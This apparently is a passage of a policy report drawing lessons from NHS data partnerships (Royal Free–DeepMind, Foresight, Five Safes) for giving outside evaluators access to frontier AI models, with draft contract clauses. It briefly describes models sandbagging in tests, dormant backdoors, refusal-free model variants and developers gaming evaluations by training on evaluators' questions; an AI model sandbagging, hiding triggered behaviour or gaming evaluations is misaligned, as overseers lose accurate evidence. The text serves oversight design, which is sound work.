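# Lessons from health data partnerships for granting external parties access to frontier AI models

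## What is shared, who holds it and who asks for it

Hospitals and national health bodies hold records on millions of patients, and university researchers, drug companies and software firms want to use them. For more than a decade, public bodies have given some of these outsiders access, under safeguards that have sometimes failed publicly. Companies that build frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, now face similar requests. Governments, independent testers and academics want to examine these models, and each developer has to decide what to show them and on what terms.

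Health bodies began writing access terms long before AI developers did, but their rules don't transfer directly to frontier AI models because the parties and the things they share are not quite the same.

### The parties to a health data partnership

NHS England, which oversees the National Health Service (NHS) in England, defines a data partnership in *A guide to effective NHS data partnerships* (2023) as an agreement that lets an external organisation use health and care "knowledge assets" for a specific purpose. These assets are health and care records and the expertise of the staff who can interpret them. The guide distinguishes four main types of partnership. In the first, an outside organisation asks for data for research and development. In the second, it also asks for help from NHS staff. In the third, a company with a solution to a healthcare problem asks for data or expertise to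 validate it, and the two sides sometimes go on to develop and adopt it together. In the fourth, an NHS organisation looks for a partner to solve a problem of its own. NHS England cites several successes, including the work of University Hospitals Birmingham with the firm Skin Analytics on an AI-powered skin cancer pathway, which it credits with sparing 40% of patients a hospital appointment.

In all four types, the health body has the records and the outsider needs its agreement to use them. We call the party that controls the records the holder and the party that gains access the recipient, because these terms also work for AI models.

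In data protection law, a data controller decides why and how personal data are used, and a data processor handles them on the controller's instructions. The hospital or national body is usually the controller and the company usually the processor, but the label depends on what each does. *A guide to controllers and processors*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), identifies the key question as who determines the purposes and means of processing. A company that started choosing its own uses for the records would therefore no longer be acting as a processor. The ICO can act against both controllers and processors, and individuals can claim compensation from either.

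Patients do not sign the contract, though the records describe them and much of the paperwork exists on their behalf. The hospital and the company need a data processing agreement, and the hospital carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out what the parties will do with the data, who will see it and what the risks are.

Recipients get different levels of access to patient records. In the most cautious arrangement, NHS staff do all the work on patient-level records and the company sees only aggregate results. For most research, NHS England wants the default to be a secure data environment (also called a trusted research environment), a controlled computer workspace where approved people analyse data that are meant to stay inside. The riskiest option is to send the company a copy of the records, normally de-identified, which means that names and other direct identifiers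 have been removed. People may still be recognisable from what remains. NHS England wants such transfers to become extremely rare, with a strong justification each time, such as the explicit consent of people in a clinical trial.

### Who asks to see a frontier model

Developers hold frontier models and give access to several kinds of recipients. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes governments, independent evaluators who test a model's safety and security, and cybersecurity specialists who use models to find and fix holes in their own systems. The specialists most resemble companies in health partnerships, because both want the asset for their own use and have no particular interest in judging its holder.

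The government bodies that seek access include both testing bodies and regulators. Testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models and their safeguards before release. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator with legal powers to demand access, and according to RUSI, developers are reluctant to let it in because of those powers. In the US, an executive order in June 2026 provided for a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold, ahead of any other partner. A regulator may therefore be the one asking for access to frontier models, whereas in a health partnership it oversees the deal from outside.

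Academics have been asking for access to frontier models for longer than most other groups. For *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed researchers. They found that lack of access often held research back, and that the access researchers needed varied greatly by field. They proposed a "research API", a programming interface through which outsiders could run experiments on a model without the developer handing over the model itself.

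Third-party evaluators, independent organisations that test a developer's models or safety practices, quickly gained more access in 2026. The nonprofit METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee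 level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

Evaluators want to work inside AI companies because testing a finished model gives them only part of the information they need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An evaluator who accepts this argument will ask to see training records and to talk to engineers, as well as to test the model. The NHS definition is a precedent of sorts, because it counts staff expertise as part of what a health body shares.

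### Weights, internals and training data

"Access to the model" can mean access to any of three assets, and losing one is a different matter from losing another.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Internals are the values the model computes as it works. They include activations, which are the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, and the scores the model gives to each possible next word or part of a word. They also include gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. An evaluator can study all of these on the developer's machines without having a copy of the weights.

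Training data are the text, images, records and conversations the model learned from. They are the closest thing a developer has to a hospital's records, because real people appear in them. Evaluators also have reason to ask about training data because they are a clue to the dangerous things a model may be able to do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

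Charnock and colleagues wrote that paper because there was no common way to describe how much access an evaluator gets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Several groups have tried to fill this gap, including RUSI, which produced a matrix relating access to risk. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each defined by how deeply an evaluator can access the model and how much information they get about it.

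Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its outputs, including its raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The evaluator can also switch off the safety filters and query a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If the public model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can give the helpful-only version the same task to learn whether the model is able to do it. However, evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that stay dormant until some trigger appears in the input.

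AL2 adds grey-box access, in which the evaluator can see or adjust some of the model's internals, and fuller information about how the developer configures and tests the model. The evaluator can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on data they choose, to see whether harmful behaviour that earlier training suppressed comes back. They can also see the probability of each output. This lets them estimate how often the model gives a dangerous answer more steadily and from fewer samples than with black-box access, which requires asking many times and counting. But an outsider can also use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

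AL3 is white-box access, with full use of activations and gradients, together with comprehensive information such as a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports. Evaluators at this level can look for sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test. A probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the activations, may detect signs of sandbagging that don't appear in the model's answers. AL3 also carries the highest security risk, because activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer the model and perhaps recover some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through an interface, or by bringing evaluators on site.

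The first two levels also come with at least 20 working days of access, the figure in the EU code, and AL3 comes with more. By comparison, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

The paper that proposes these levels based them on what companies had disclosed by January 2026. It reported that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, and that no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about training data than AL1 calls for. Both statements are now out of date. OpenAI's text, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), offers assessors model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, will analyse the internals. But its findings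 are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Deep access is evidently possible, but whether it amounts to outside scrutiny depends on whom the evaluator answers to, which the AL scale does not measure.

### The Five Safes

Health and statistical bodies already have a common vocabulary for access, and it is older than any frontier model. The UK's Office for National Statistics developed the framework in 2003 to describe its Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a secure centre where researchers worked on confidential data. The fullest account of it comes from Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, a 2016 working paper. The data owner answers one question under each heading:

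- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** can the owner trust these researchers to use the data properly?
- **Safe settings:** does the place or system in which they work limit unauthorised use?
- **Safe data:** how much risk of disclosure lies in the data themselves?
- **Safe outputs:** could the results give away confidential information?

"Safe" is a little misleading here because each heading is a scale. Desai and colleagues describe "safe" as "a measure, not a state". The owner of a file that anyone can download from the web has no control over people or projects, so nearly all the protection has to come from what the owner did to the data beforehand. A secure laboratory can hold far more revealing records because the room, the training and the checks on results also protect them.

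The paper adds two rules for using the list. The first is that the owner should judge each heading on its own, as far as possible. In the paper's example, someone asks whether researchers may use a certain dataset for epidemiology and is told that it depends on the facility. That doesn't answer the question, because the quality of the computer room has no bearing on whether the research is proper. The second rule is that the owner must then consider the headings together, because even an entirely proper project cannot go ahead if there is nowhere secure to do it.

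NHS secure data environments must follow the framework, according to NHS England's *Secure Data Environments (SDEs)*. The one-line version in NHS England's *Security and privacy* adds that safe projects are those that the data owners approve for the public good. Desai and colleagues also write mainly with a public body in mind, a statistics office, although they say their arguments apply to private owners too.

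### An analogy with the roles reversed

That NHS line doesn't work for a frontier model, because the owner is the developer and the project is often an inquiry into whether the developer's product is dangerous. Desai and colleagues ask what an owner should do when the results are critical of the owner, and count this among the harder questions under safe projects. Such results occasionally embarrass a statistics office, but an AI developer has to expect them whenever it lets an evaluator in.

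Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but readers outside the company can't check. A hospital that withheld patient details from a published study would not normally raise the same doubt, because the hospital is not the subject of the study.

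The consequences of refusing access also differ. If a hospital refuses a company, the public may lose a useful product, whereas if an AI developer refuses an evaluator, the public loses a check on the developer, and the developer may benefit. The financial concerns are different too. NHS England tells health bodies always to charge for access so that they do not subsidise their partners, while Anthropic says an evaluator needs, among other things, to hold no equity in the company it examines.

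The harms also differ. A leaked medical record harms a particular person, who may never learn of the leak. A stolen model harms its developer commercially and could harm people who have no connection with either party, for example if the thief uses it for cyberattacks. As a result, the most familiar health safeguard, removing names from the data, has no obvious counterpart for AI models. It makes a medical dataset safer and preserves much of its research value. But an evaluator cannot measure a dangerous capability after it has been removed from the model, and even AL1 calls for versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

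In both cases, nobody can reliably recall a copy. If a partnership that uses a secure data environment breaks down, the health body can cut off access to the data at any point. If it has sent the data out, it has to rely on a contract requiring the company to return or destroy them, and on the company having kept no copy. The same applies to models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and RUSI recounts that the company suspended access for every customer rather than try to tell them apart. It could do so because customers used the models through services it controlled. A developer cannot withdraw weights stored on someone else's disk, or make an evaluator forget what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues worry particularly about what evaluators remember, since one who works for several developers could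 unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

The case for borrowing safeguards from health data partnerships rests on an analogy that is stronger for some safeguards than for others. A workspace that keeps the data or model under the holder's control addresses copying, which is a problem in both fields. A rule that the holder must approve every question protects patients when a company asks for too much, but applied unchanged to AI models, it would let a company block questions from the people examining it. Each safeguard therefore has to be assessed separately, based on what it protects and from whom.

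## Limiting access to a stated purpose

Purpose limitation is the rule that someone who gets data or access for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. It was one of the eight principles of the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, and it is also in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced that Act in May 2018.

A health body that limits access to a stated purpose takes four steps. First, it writes down what the recipient will do with the records, in enough detail for others to tell whether a later use fits. Second, it finds a legal basis for that purpose, such as the patients' consent, and checks that the plan also meets its separate legal duty of confidence to patients. Third, it works out the smallest amount of data the purpose requires. Fourth, if anyone later wants the same records for something else, it repeats the process and seeks fresh approval. A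 vague purpose such as "improving care" undermines these steps because nobody can tell how many records it requires or what would count as a new use.

### DeepMind at the Royal Free

In November 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, began working with DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, on an app called Streams. The app checked test results for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and alerted the right clinician by phone. According to Osborne Clarke's *Developing health apps*, the trust streamed identifiable data on 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, at first to test the app's safety, and the project took on further functions as it developed.

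The trust and DeepMind thought they had a legal basis because they regarded the work as direct care. Staff who treat a patient normally read that patient's notes without asking, because the patient would expect them to and the law treats this expectation as implied consent. In June 2016 medConfidential, which campaigns on the confidentiality of health records, complained to regulators. In February 2017 the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, called the basis for copying the data "inappropriate" (medConfidential, *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*, 2017).

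The ICO ruled against the trust on 3 July 2017 and did not accept that testing an app was direct care. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the core of the reasoning was that a person who had visited the Royal Free's emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a third party to have their data for testing a new mobile app. A safety test may well help later patients, but it doesn't treat the people whose records it uses.

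The ICO also found that the trust had not shown that providing 1.6 million records for the test was necessary and proportionate. The ICO could reach this finding without saying how many records would have been right, because the trust had to justify the number it used. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports breaches of at least four of the Act's principles. The trust also could not argue that the rules were new. SCL's *Royal Free and the Road to Hell* notes that a privacy impact assessment, the forerunner of today's DPIA, had been good practice for years.

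The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Instead, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, asked it to sign an undertaking, a formal promise rather than a statutory penalty. According to the ICO's press release on the ruling, *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit. Lawyers at A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, attribute the absence of a fine to the legal test at the time, which required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. They find it hard to see how this breach could have met that test. Streams continued to use the data while the trust addressed the problems.

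DeepMind's role in this is debatable. Its *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* stressed that the company had acted only as a data processor, on the trust's instructions, and that nobody had raised a concern about security. Denham's letter to the trust confirmed the first point. A&O Shearman call DeepMind's involvement largely a red herring. They argue that if the hospital had built and tested Streams alone, it would still have failed to inform its patients, and the testing would still have fallen outside direct care.

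That answer is good on the legal basis but weaker on what patients expected, since the ICO mentioned access by a third party in its reasoning. DeepMind also admitted that the first agreement, in 2015, could have been much more detailed about the project and the rules for handling the data, and that it had not publicised the work. The two parties replaced the agreement with a far fuller one in 2016.

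If DeepMind did keep to its instructions, a stricter clause on what it could do would not have prevented the breach. The hospital and the company had agreed on a purpose that suited them both, and the people with a reason to object did not know about it. An AI developer and an evaluator could do the same if, for example, the developer shared thousands of users' conversations so that the evaluator could study how people misuse a model. Both would have a respectable reason, but "safety" is as easy to interpret too broadly as "direct care". The users would have much the same complaint as the Royal Free's patients, that their data was used for a purpose they did not know about.

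### Foresight and the Covid-19 records

The dispute over Foresight was about the last of the four steps, fresh approval for a new use. Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next events in a patient's medical history from the earlier ones. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, on de-identified records of about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dating from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

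Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), and NHS England had collected it for Covid-19 purposes only. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that anyone was using the data to train an AI model. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO. The RCGP (2025) pointed out that GPs are data controllers, and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review.

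*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health, 2025) reports NHS England's defence that approved researchers had done the work in a secure environment that outsiders could not enter, that NHS staff checked any results before they left, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. The first two points are about people, settings and outputs. They don't help establish whether this was a proper project for this data. Under the Five Safes framework, the data owner should judge that question separately.

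The third point is relevant, but the GPs' representatives reviewed the agreement, not Foresight itself. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Baroness Merron (2025) listed eight reviews of the agreement by the health service's independent advisers between June 2020 and November 2022. The GP advisory group gave its advice in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, according to medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). The agreement covered a whole programme of research on Covid-19 and heart disease. A board set up by the programme approved each project within it, and NHS England's representative on the board also had to agree.

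An umbrella approval of this kind made sense in 2020, when researchers needed answers in weeks. The group medConfidential accepts this, but objects that the approval stayed in place. It says that more than 100 projects went ahead without individual scrutiny by NHS England's own advisers. NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) record that, by the time of the pause, NHS England had already told the researchers to start no new projects under the agreement. The projects still waiting for approval went to the independent advisers instead, who declined to support most of them, by medConfidential's count.

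The harder question is whether Foresight was Covid-19 research at all. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, insisted that it was. The researchers did test predictions of Covid-19 outcomes. But a model that has learned to predict any medical event from any history can predict a heart attack as readily as a Covid-19 admission, and NHS England's case study includes use "beyond COVID-19-related research" among the team's future aims. In an ordinary study, the analysis and its result serve much the same purpose, but a team can train a general-purpose model for a permitted purpose and end up with something suited to many others.

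NHS England also made the broader claim that the GDPR did not apply because the training data was anonymised, according to a spokesperson quoted in DESIblitz, an online magazine. If that were right, data protection law's purpose limitation principle would not apply either, and only the Covid-19 rules and the agreement would hold the researchers to their purpose. medConfidential replied that NHS England had replaced names and numbers with a code, and that the ICO's guidance treats such data as still personal. The group says that if a woman has given birth three times, the combination of dates is almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognised her by it could read the rest of her history. The campaigners' argument seems stronger on this point.

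Foresight was still on hold in 2026, and little of what the ICO decided is public. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of information requests, shows that in September 2025 the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. Most of what is known comes from *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, which is not neutral because it briefed the ICO against the project. According to medConfidential, the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential also reports that the ICO still accepted Foresight as a Covid-19 project, because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance that it was one.

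In a passage of their August 2026 preprint that medConfidential quotes, the researchers reported that they had trained several versions of the model but had not yet asked to take any results out when the pause came. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has since submitted the project for approval. The model remains in the secure environment because it may contain patient data.

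### Changing the purpose afterwards

The government lawfully opened the Covid-19 records to new uses in February 2026, when the Health Secretary issued formal directions to NHS England. Gray (2026) set these out for NHS England's board in *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. The directions let approved studies receive GP data for research unrelated to Covid-19, but only on participants who have given explicit consent, or who lack capacity and whom the study may lawfully include. NHS England audited how the first three applicants, UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, had obtained consent. The studies may pass the data on to other researchers only through a secure data environment. In *GP Data for Consented Research service*, NHS England tells patients that this is "a new purpose" for data it already collects.

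Foresight could not have used this route, because the 57 million people whose data it used had never been asked for consent. Doctors' representatives still warned, in Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025), that repurposing the dataset without asking patients could damage fragile trust, and medConfidential says the government formally tore up a promise. The consent condition answers much of this criticism, since the people whose data moves have agreed to it, but patients who relied on "Covid only" in 2020 have since learned that a minister can change the purpose, and the next minister may set looser conditions.

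A company can also press for such a change. Palantir, a US software company, runs the Federated Data Platform, which connects data across the NHS in England. When the government set up the platform in 2023, ministers told MPs that it would exclude GP data. In February 2026, a senior Palantir executive sent the then health minister, Zubir Ahmed, a briefing note by WhatsApp. The note called the logic of joining GP and hospital data "unarguable", acknowledged that the previous government had ruled it out, and advised the minister to pre-empt the controversy. The non-profit Foxglove obtained the messages. In *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data*, its advocacy director, Campbell (2026), presents them as evidence of privileged access. Foxglove wants the NHS to end Palantir's contract, which the government was reviewing in November.

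Palantir's note asked the government to widen the purpose limit. Any supplier may ask for this, and asking did not breach the limit. But Palantir asked in private, after it had become the platform's operator, and the limit rested only on a ministerial assurance. The doctors and patients who had relied on that assurance learned of the request nine months later from a campaign group. A purpose limit is much more useful if the holder has to announce any request to widen it before deciding.

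### Writing a purpose clause for model access

A contract between an AI developer and an evaluator can state a purpose just as a data sharing agreement does. The clause on the evaluator's side might read:

> The Evaluator may use Model version [X], including the variant without refusal training, to measure the capabilities listed in the Schedule, using the tests described there. The Evaluator may add a test that serves the same purpose after telling the Developer in writing. The Evaluator shall not use the Model's outputs or internals to train or improve another general-purpose model, and shall not use unpublished results for another client or its own products. Nothing in this clause restricts the Evaluator's agreed right to publish or its freedom to report serious danger to a public authority.

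The second sentence deliberately departs from health practice. A researcher who wants to use patient records for a new purpose must wait for approval, whereas the evaluator only has to notify the developer. The developer can then raise a security problem but cannot veto the new use.

Naming the model version in the agreement makes clear which model a finding describes and prevents the evaluator from treating permission to test one model as permission to explore anything else on the company's servers. But developers update their models often, and a clause tied to one version would expire with it. For longer arrangements, the schedule could also cover named successors and checkpoints saved during training, so that the developer couldn't end an inquiry by releasing an update.

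The ban on training rival models addresses a legitimate concern, since a strong model's outputs are useful for training a weaker one. The ban has to be limited to general-purpose models, because fine-tuning and probes also involve training, and a ban on all training would rule out the tests that deep access is meant to allow.

Reuse of results is the hardest part to draft. Developers worry that their methods will reach a competitor, but the public benefits when an evaluator compares several companies' models, and evaluators improve by applying lessons from one model to the next. The clause above therefore bars commercial reuse of unpublished results but lets evaluators reuse general know-how. A cautious developer will probably find this too permissive.

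The other two steps of purpose limitation, finding a legal basis and taking only what the purpose needs, apply only partly to AI models. The first matters little for model weights, because the developer can give permission to use them, but it does matter when the evaluator sees users' conversations or personal information in the training data. The second makes sense in principle, since some tests need much less access than others. The Royal Free ruling, however, put the burden of proof on the party that had chosen to supply so many records. A developer could pass that burden on by requiring evaluators to prove they need internal access before they have seen anything that might prove it. It would be fairer to settle in advance which level of access goes with each kind of question, and the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose could be a starting point.

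The developer needs a clause of its own, which has no close parallel in a hospital's agreement with a researcher:

> The Developer shall use the Evaluator's questions, scoring methods and session logs only to provide and secure the access. The Developer shall not train a model on them, use them to choose between versions of a model, or pass them to staff who do either. The Developer may correct a weakness the Evaluator reports, using its own material.

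A developer that runs the model on its own servers can usually read every question the evaluator asks. If those questions enter the training data, the next version may score well because it has learned the answers, or it may learn to refuse those exact requests while still helping with slightly different ones. Choosing the version that does best on the evaluator's questions has a similar but slower effect. A developer ought to fix what an evaluator finds, but it should use fresh examples so that the original questions remain a valid test of the fix.

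### Noticing a breach

The holder's own checks did not reveal the problem in either health case. The Royal Free had been sending data for about seven months when medConfidential complained. Foresight ran inside a controlled environment from 2023, and the GP bodies' objection became public only after a press release announced the model in May 2025. The environment's controls could keep the data inside but could not detect that training a general model fell outside "Covid-19 purposes", because that was a matter of interpretation, and the people interpreting the terms were satisfied with the use. medConfidential also alleges that every project could access all the data the consortium held. If so, the access records could not show which data a given project had needed.

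Use outside the stated purpose is easier to detect when the purpose is a closed list. If an evaluator has permission to run twelve named tests, a reviewer can compare the session logs with the list and ask about anything extra. But much of the most valuable work on frontier models can't be listed in advance. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, follow whatever looks promising. The staff METR has placed inside Anthropic are there partly to find problems nobody has thought to list. Almost any query fits a purpose as broad as "look for anything dangerous".

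A developer can't tell from the queries alone whether an evaluator is keeping to the stated purpose. An evaluator who asks a model for help with a cyberattack may be measuring the model's abilities or planning to carry out the attack, and the queries would be the same. The difference is in what the evaluator does with the answer, which the developer often can't see.

Some breaches would still leave traces. Someone collecting material to train a rival model needs many outputs across a wide range of subjects, whereas a tester tends to return to the same problem with small variations. Large transfers out of the workspace and heavy use after testing had finished would also stand out. These signs can only suggest a breach, and a careful person could avoid most of them.

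A running record of reasons would help more. Whenever evaluators start a new line of inquiry, they could write a sentence or two on what they are looking for and why it bears on safety. A reviewer could later compare a sample of these notes with the logs. The notes would not need approval, so they wouldn't slow the work much, but they would make it harder to invent a justification afterwards, which is roughly what medConfidential accuses Foresight's backers of doing. The reviewer should not work for the developer, because the notes would show what the evaluators suspect.

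The developer's breaches may be even harder to notice, because an evaluator can't see what goes into the next training run. The evaluator can hold back some questions and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on questions already used. A large gap would suggest that the used questions had leaked into training, though it wouldn't show whether the leak was deliberate. Evaluators with access to training data could search it for their questions directly, which is a practical reason to give them that access.

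### Government use beyond safety testing

Governments are unusual recipients because they may want to use a model as well as test it. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which was already a customer, disagreed publicly about how the department could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of people within the United States or in weapons that operate with no human involved. The department wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use. It said it had no interest in doing either, but objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military operations. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the restrictions. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court in March.

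A contract without a purpose clause permits "any lawful use." The government and Anthropic each had a reasonable point about this. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management, so it seems odd for the company to decide what an elected government's forces may do. But the law on surveillance and weapons predates these models, and a use can be lawful simply because legislators haven't addressed it yet. Hospitals mostly avoid this argument because health data law binds them and the recipient to a purpose regardless of their contract. Anthropic had only its contract terms, and the recipient was powerful enough to punish it for insisting on them.

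The limits would be hard to enforce even where a government accepts them. A developer can monitor use on its own service but sees much less once a model runs on a classified network. It may then have to rely on the customer's word, as a hospital does after sending out a copy of its records.

The same problem could arise with safety testing. A government body that measures how well a model finds software flaws will learn what those flaws are, and intelligence agencies could use that knowledge. The preview under the June 2026 executive order could give them a head start. An agreement with a government tester should therefore state that access is for testing, and bar the tester from giving the model, its less restricted variants or any software flaws found to military, intelligence or police bodies for operational use. Specialists from those bodies might still help run the tests, since they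 often know most about the dangers, but they would work under the tester's terms. An agency that wanted the model for its own work would have to negotiate a separate agreement that named the use.

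## Bringing the analyst to the data or the model

Once a recipient has a copy of the records, the data holder can do little to enforce a purpose clause except ask how the recipient is using them. Health bodies increasingly avoid this problem by keeping the records on their own computers and having analysts work on them there. AI developers can do much the same with a model. In 2026, one developer tried a version that also hid the evaluator's questions from the developer.

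### Why health bodies moved away from copies

For years, researchers in England who wanted patient records typically received a file. The health body removed the names, replaced each NHS number with a code (pseudonymisation), signed a contract and sent the data to a university or company. Each transfer created another copy to protect, and patients could still be identified despite the codes.

The main English case for changing this came from *Better, Broader, Safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022), a review that the health secretary had commissioned. The review team interviewed over 300 people and made 185 recommendations, according to the Bennett Institute (2022), the Oxford research group that led the work. The most relevant recommendation here, included in the UK government's executive summary of the review, was that the NHS should map all its bulk flows of pseudonymised GP data, then shut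 them down wherever possible once trusted research environments could meet researchers' reasonable needs. According to the charity Future Care Capital, the review also called for such environments to be used for any research that posed a privacy risk, unless the patients had agreed to their data going elsewhere. The government took up the idea in its Data Saves Lives strategy, as Understanding Patient Data notes.

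The condition about researchers' needs suggests that the environments did not yet meet those needs in 2022. If the NHS had closed the old route before they did, it would have protected patients partly by stopping useful research.

### A session in a secure data environment

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether people who take a certain blood pressure drug have fewer strokes. They apply to the data holder, stating their question, the records they need and who will see those records. The holder's reviewers check the purpose and the legal basis. The epidemiologist takes a course in handling confidential data, their university signs an agreement, and the holder sets up a workspace with only the tables and years the study needs.

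The epidemiologist then logs in from an ordinary laptop, with a password and a second proof of identity, and sees a remote desktop. The records and software stay on the holder's servers. The epidemiologist can write code in the usual statistical languages, run it on patient-level data and draw charts. The workspace has no open connection to the internet, blocks copying and pasting to the laptop, and has no download function for the raw data. It also logs what each user does. To publish a table, the epidemiologist asks for its release, and a checker looks for anything that could identify a patient.

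Users commonly complain about delays, tools and computing power. Approval can take months, and changing the research question may require another application. Because the workspace can't download software from the internet, users may have to ask administrators for a package they could install on their own computers with one command. Many environments have enough computing power for conventional statistics but not for training a large model. Foresight's researchers, for instance, relied on two outside suppliers for computing power.

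Goldacre and Morley proposed reducing the delays by approving researchers faster when they work in a safer setting. The UK government's summary calls for rules that give trusted users of these environments faster access, and for every environment to publish logs of all activity. This trade is reasonable, because a holder that adds a secure workspace but keeps all its old approval procedures burdens researchers twice for the same protection.

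### Meta's LLaMA weights

In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language models much as health bodies used to release records. Researchers applied for the weights, and those Meta approved received a copy under a licence for non-commercial research. The weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week after the announcement, according to an essay by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish on the AI Alignment Forum. In Five Safes terms, Meta had considered the people and their projects but had no control over the setting.

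The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. It had reportedly shared a 70-billion-parameter model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit, and that Mistral had shared its model for product development. They still treat both as warnings about audits, which seems fair because a file is equally easy to copy whatever the reason for sending it. They also note that LLaMA's leak set off a wave of innovation with open models. Even so, Meta no longer had any say in who used the model.

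Developers of closed models have been more careful since. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights in order to keep test questions private.

### Query interfaces and supervised rooms

The simplest alternative to sending weights is a query interface. The evaluator sends prompts to the developer's servers and gets answers back, and the developer can limit the number of prompts. Volkov and colleagues consider such an interface effective at preventing leaks but too restrictive for a good audit. They argue that research into a model's internal workings is almost impossible without gradients.

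An interface can give evaluators more than a model's answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. This is the nearest equivalent to the epidemiologist's remote desktop, and the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed has the same aim. Some risks remain even if the weights never move. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluations. Besides theft, they include the reconstruction of a model's capabilities, stolen login credentials and access that continues after it should have ended.

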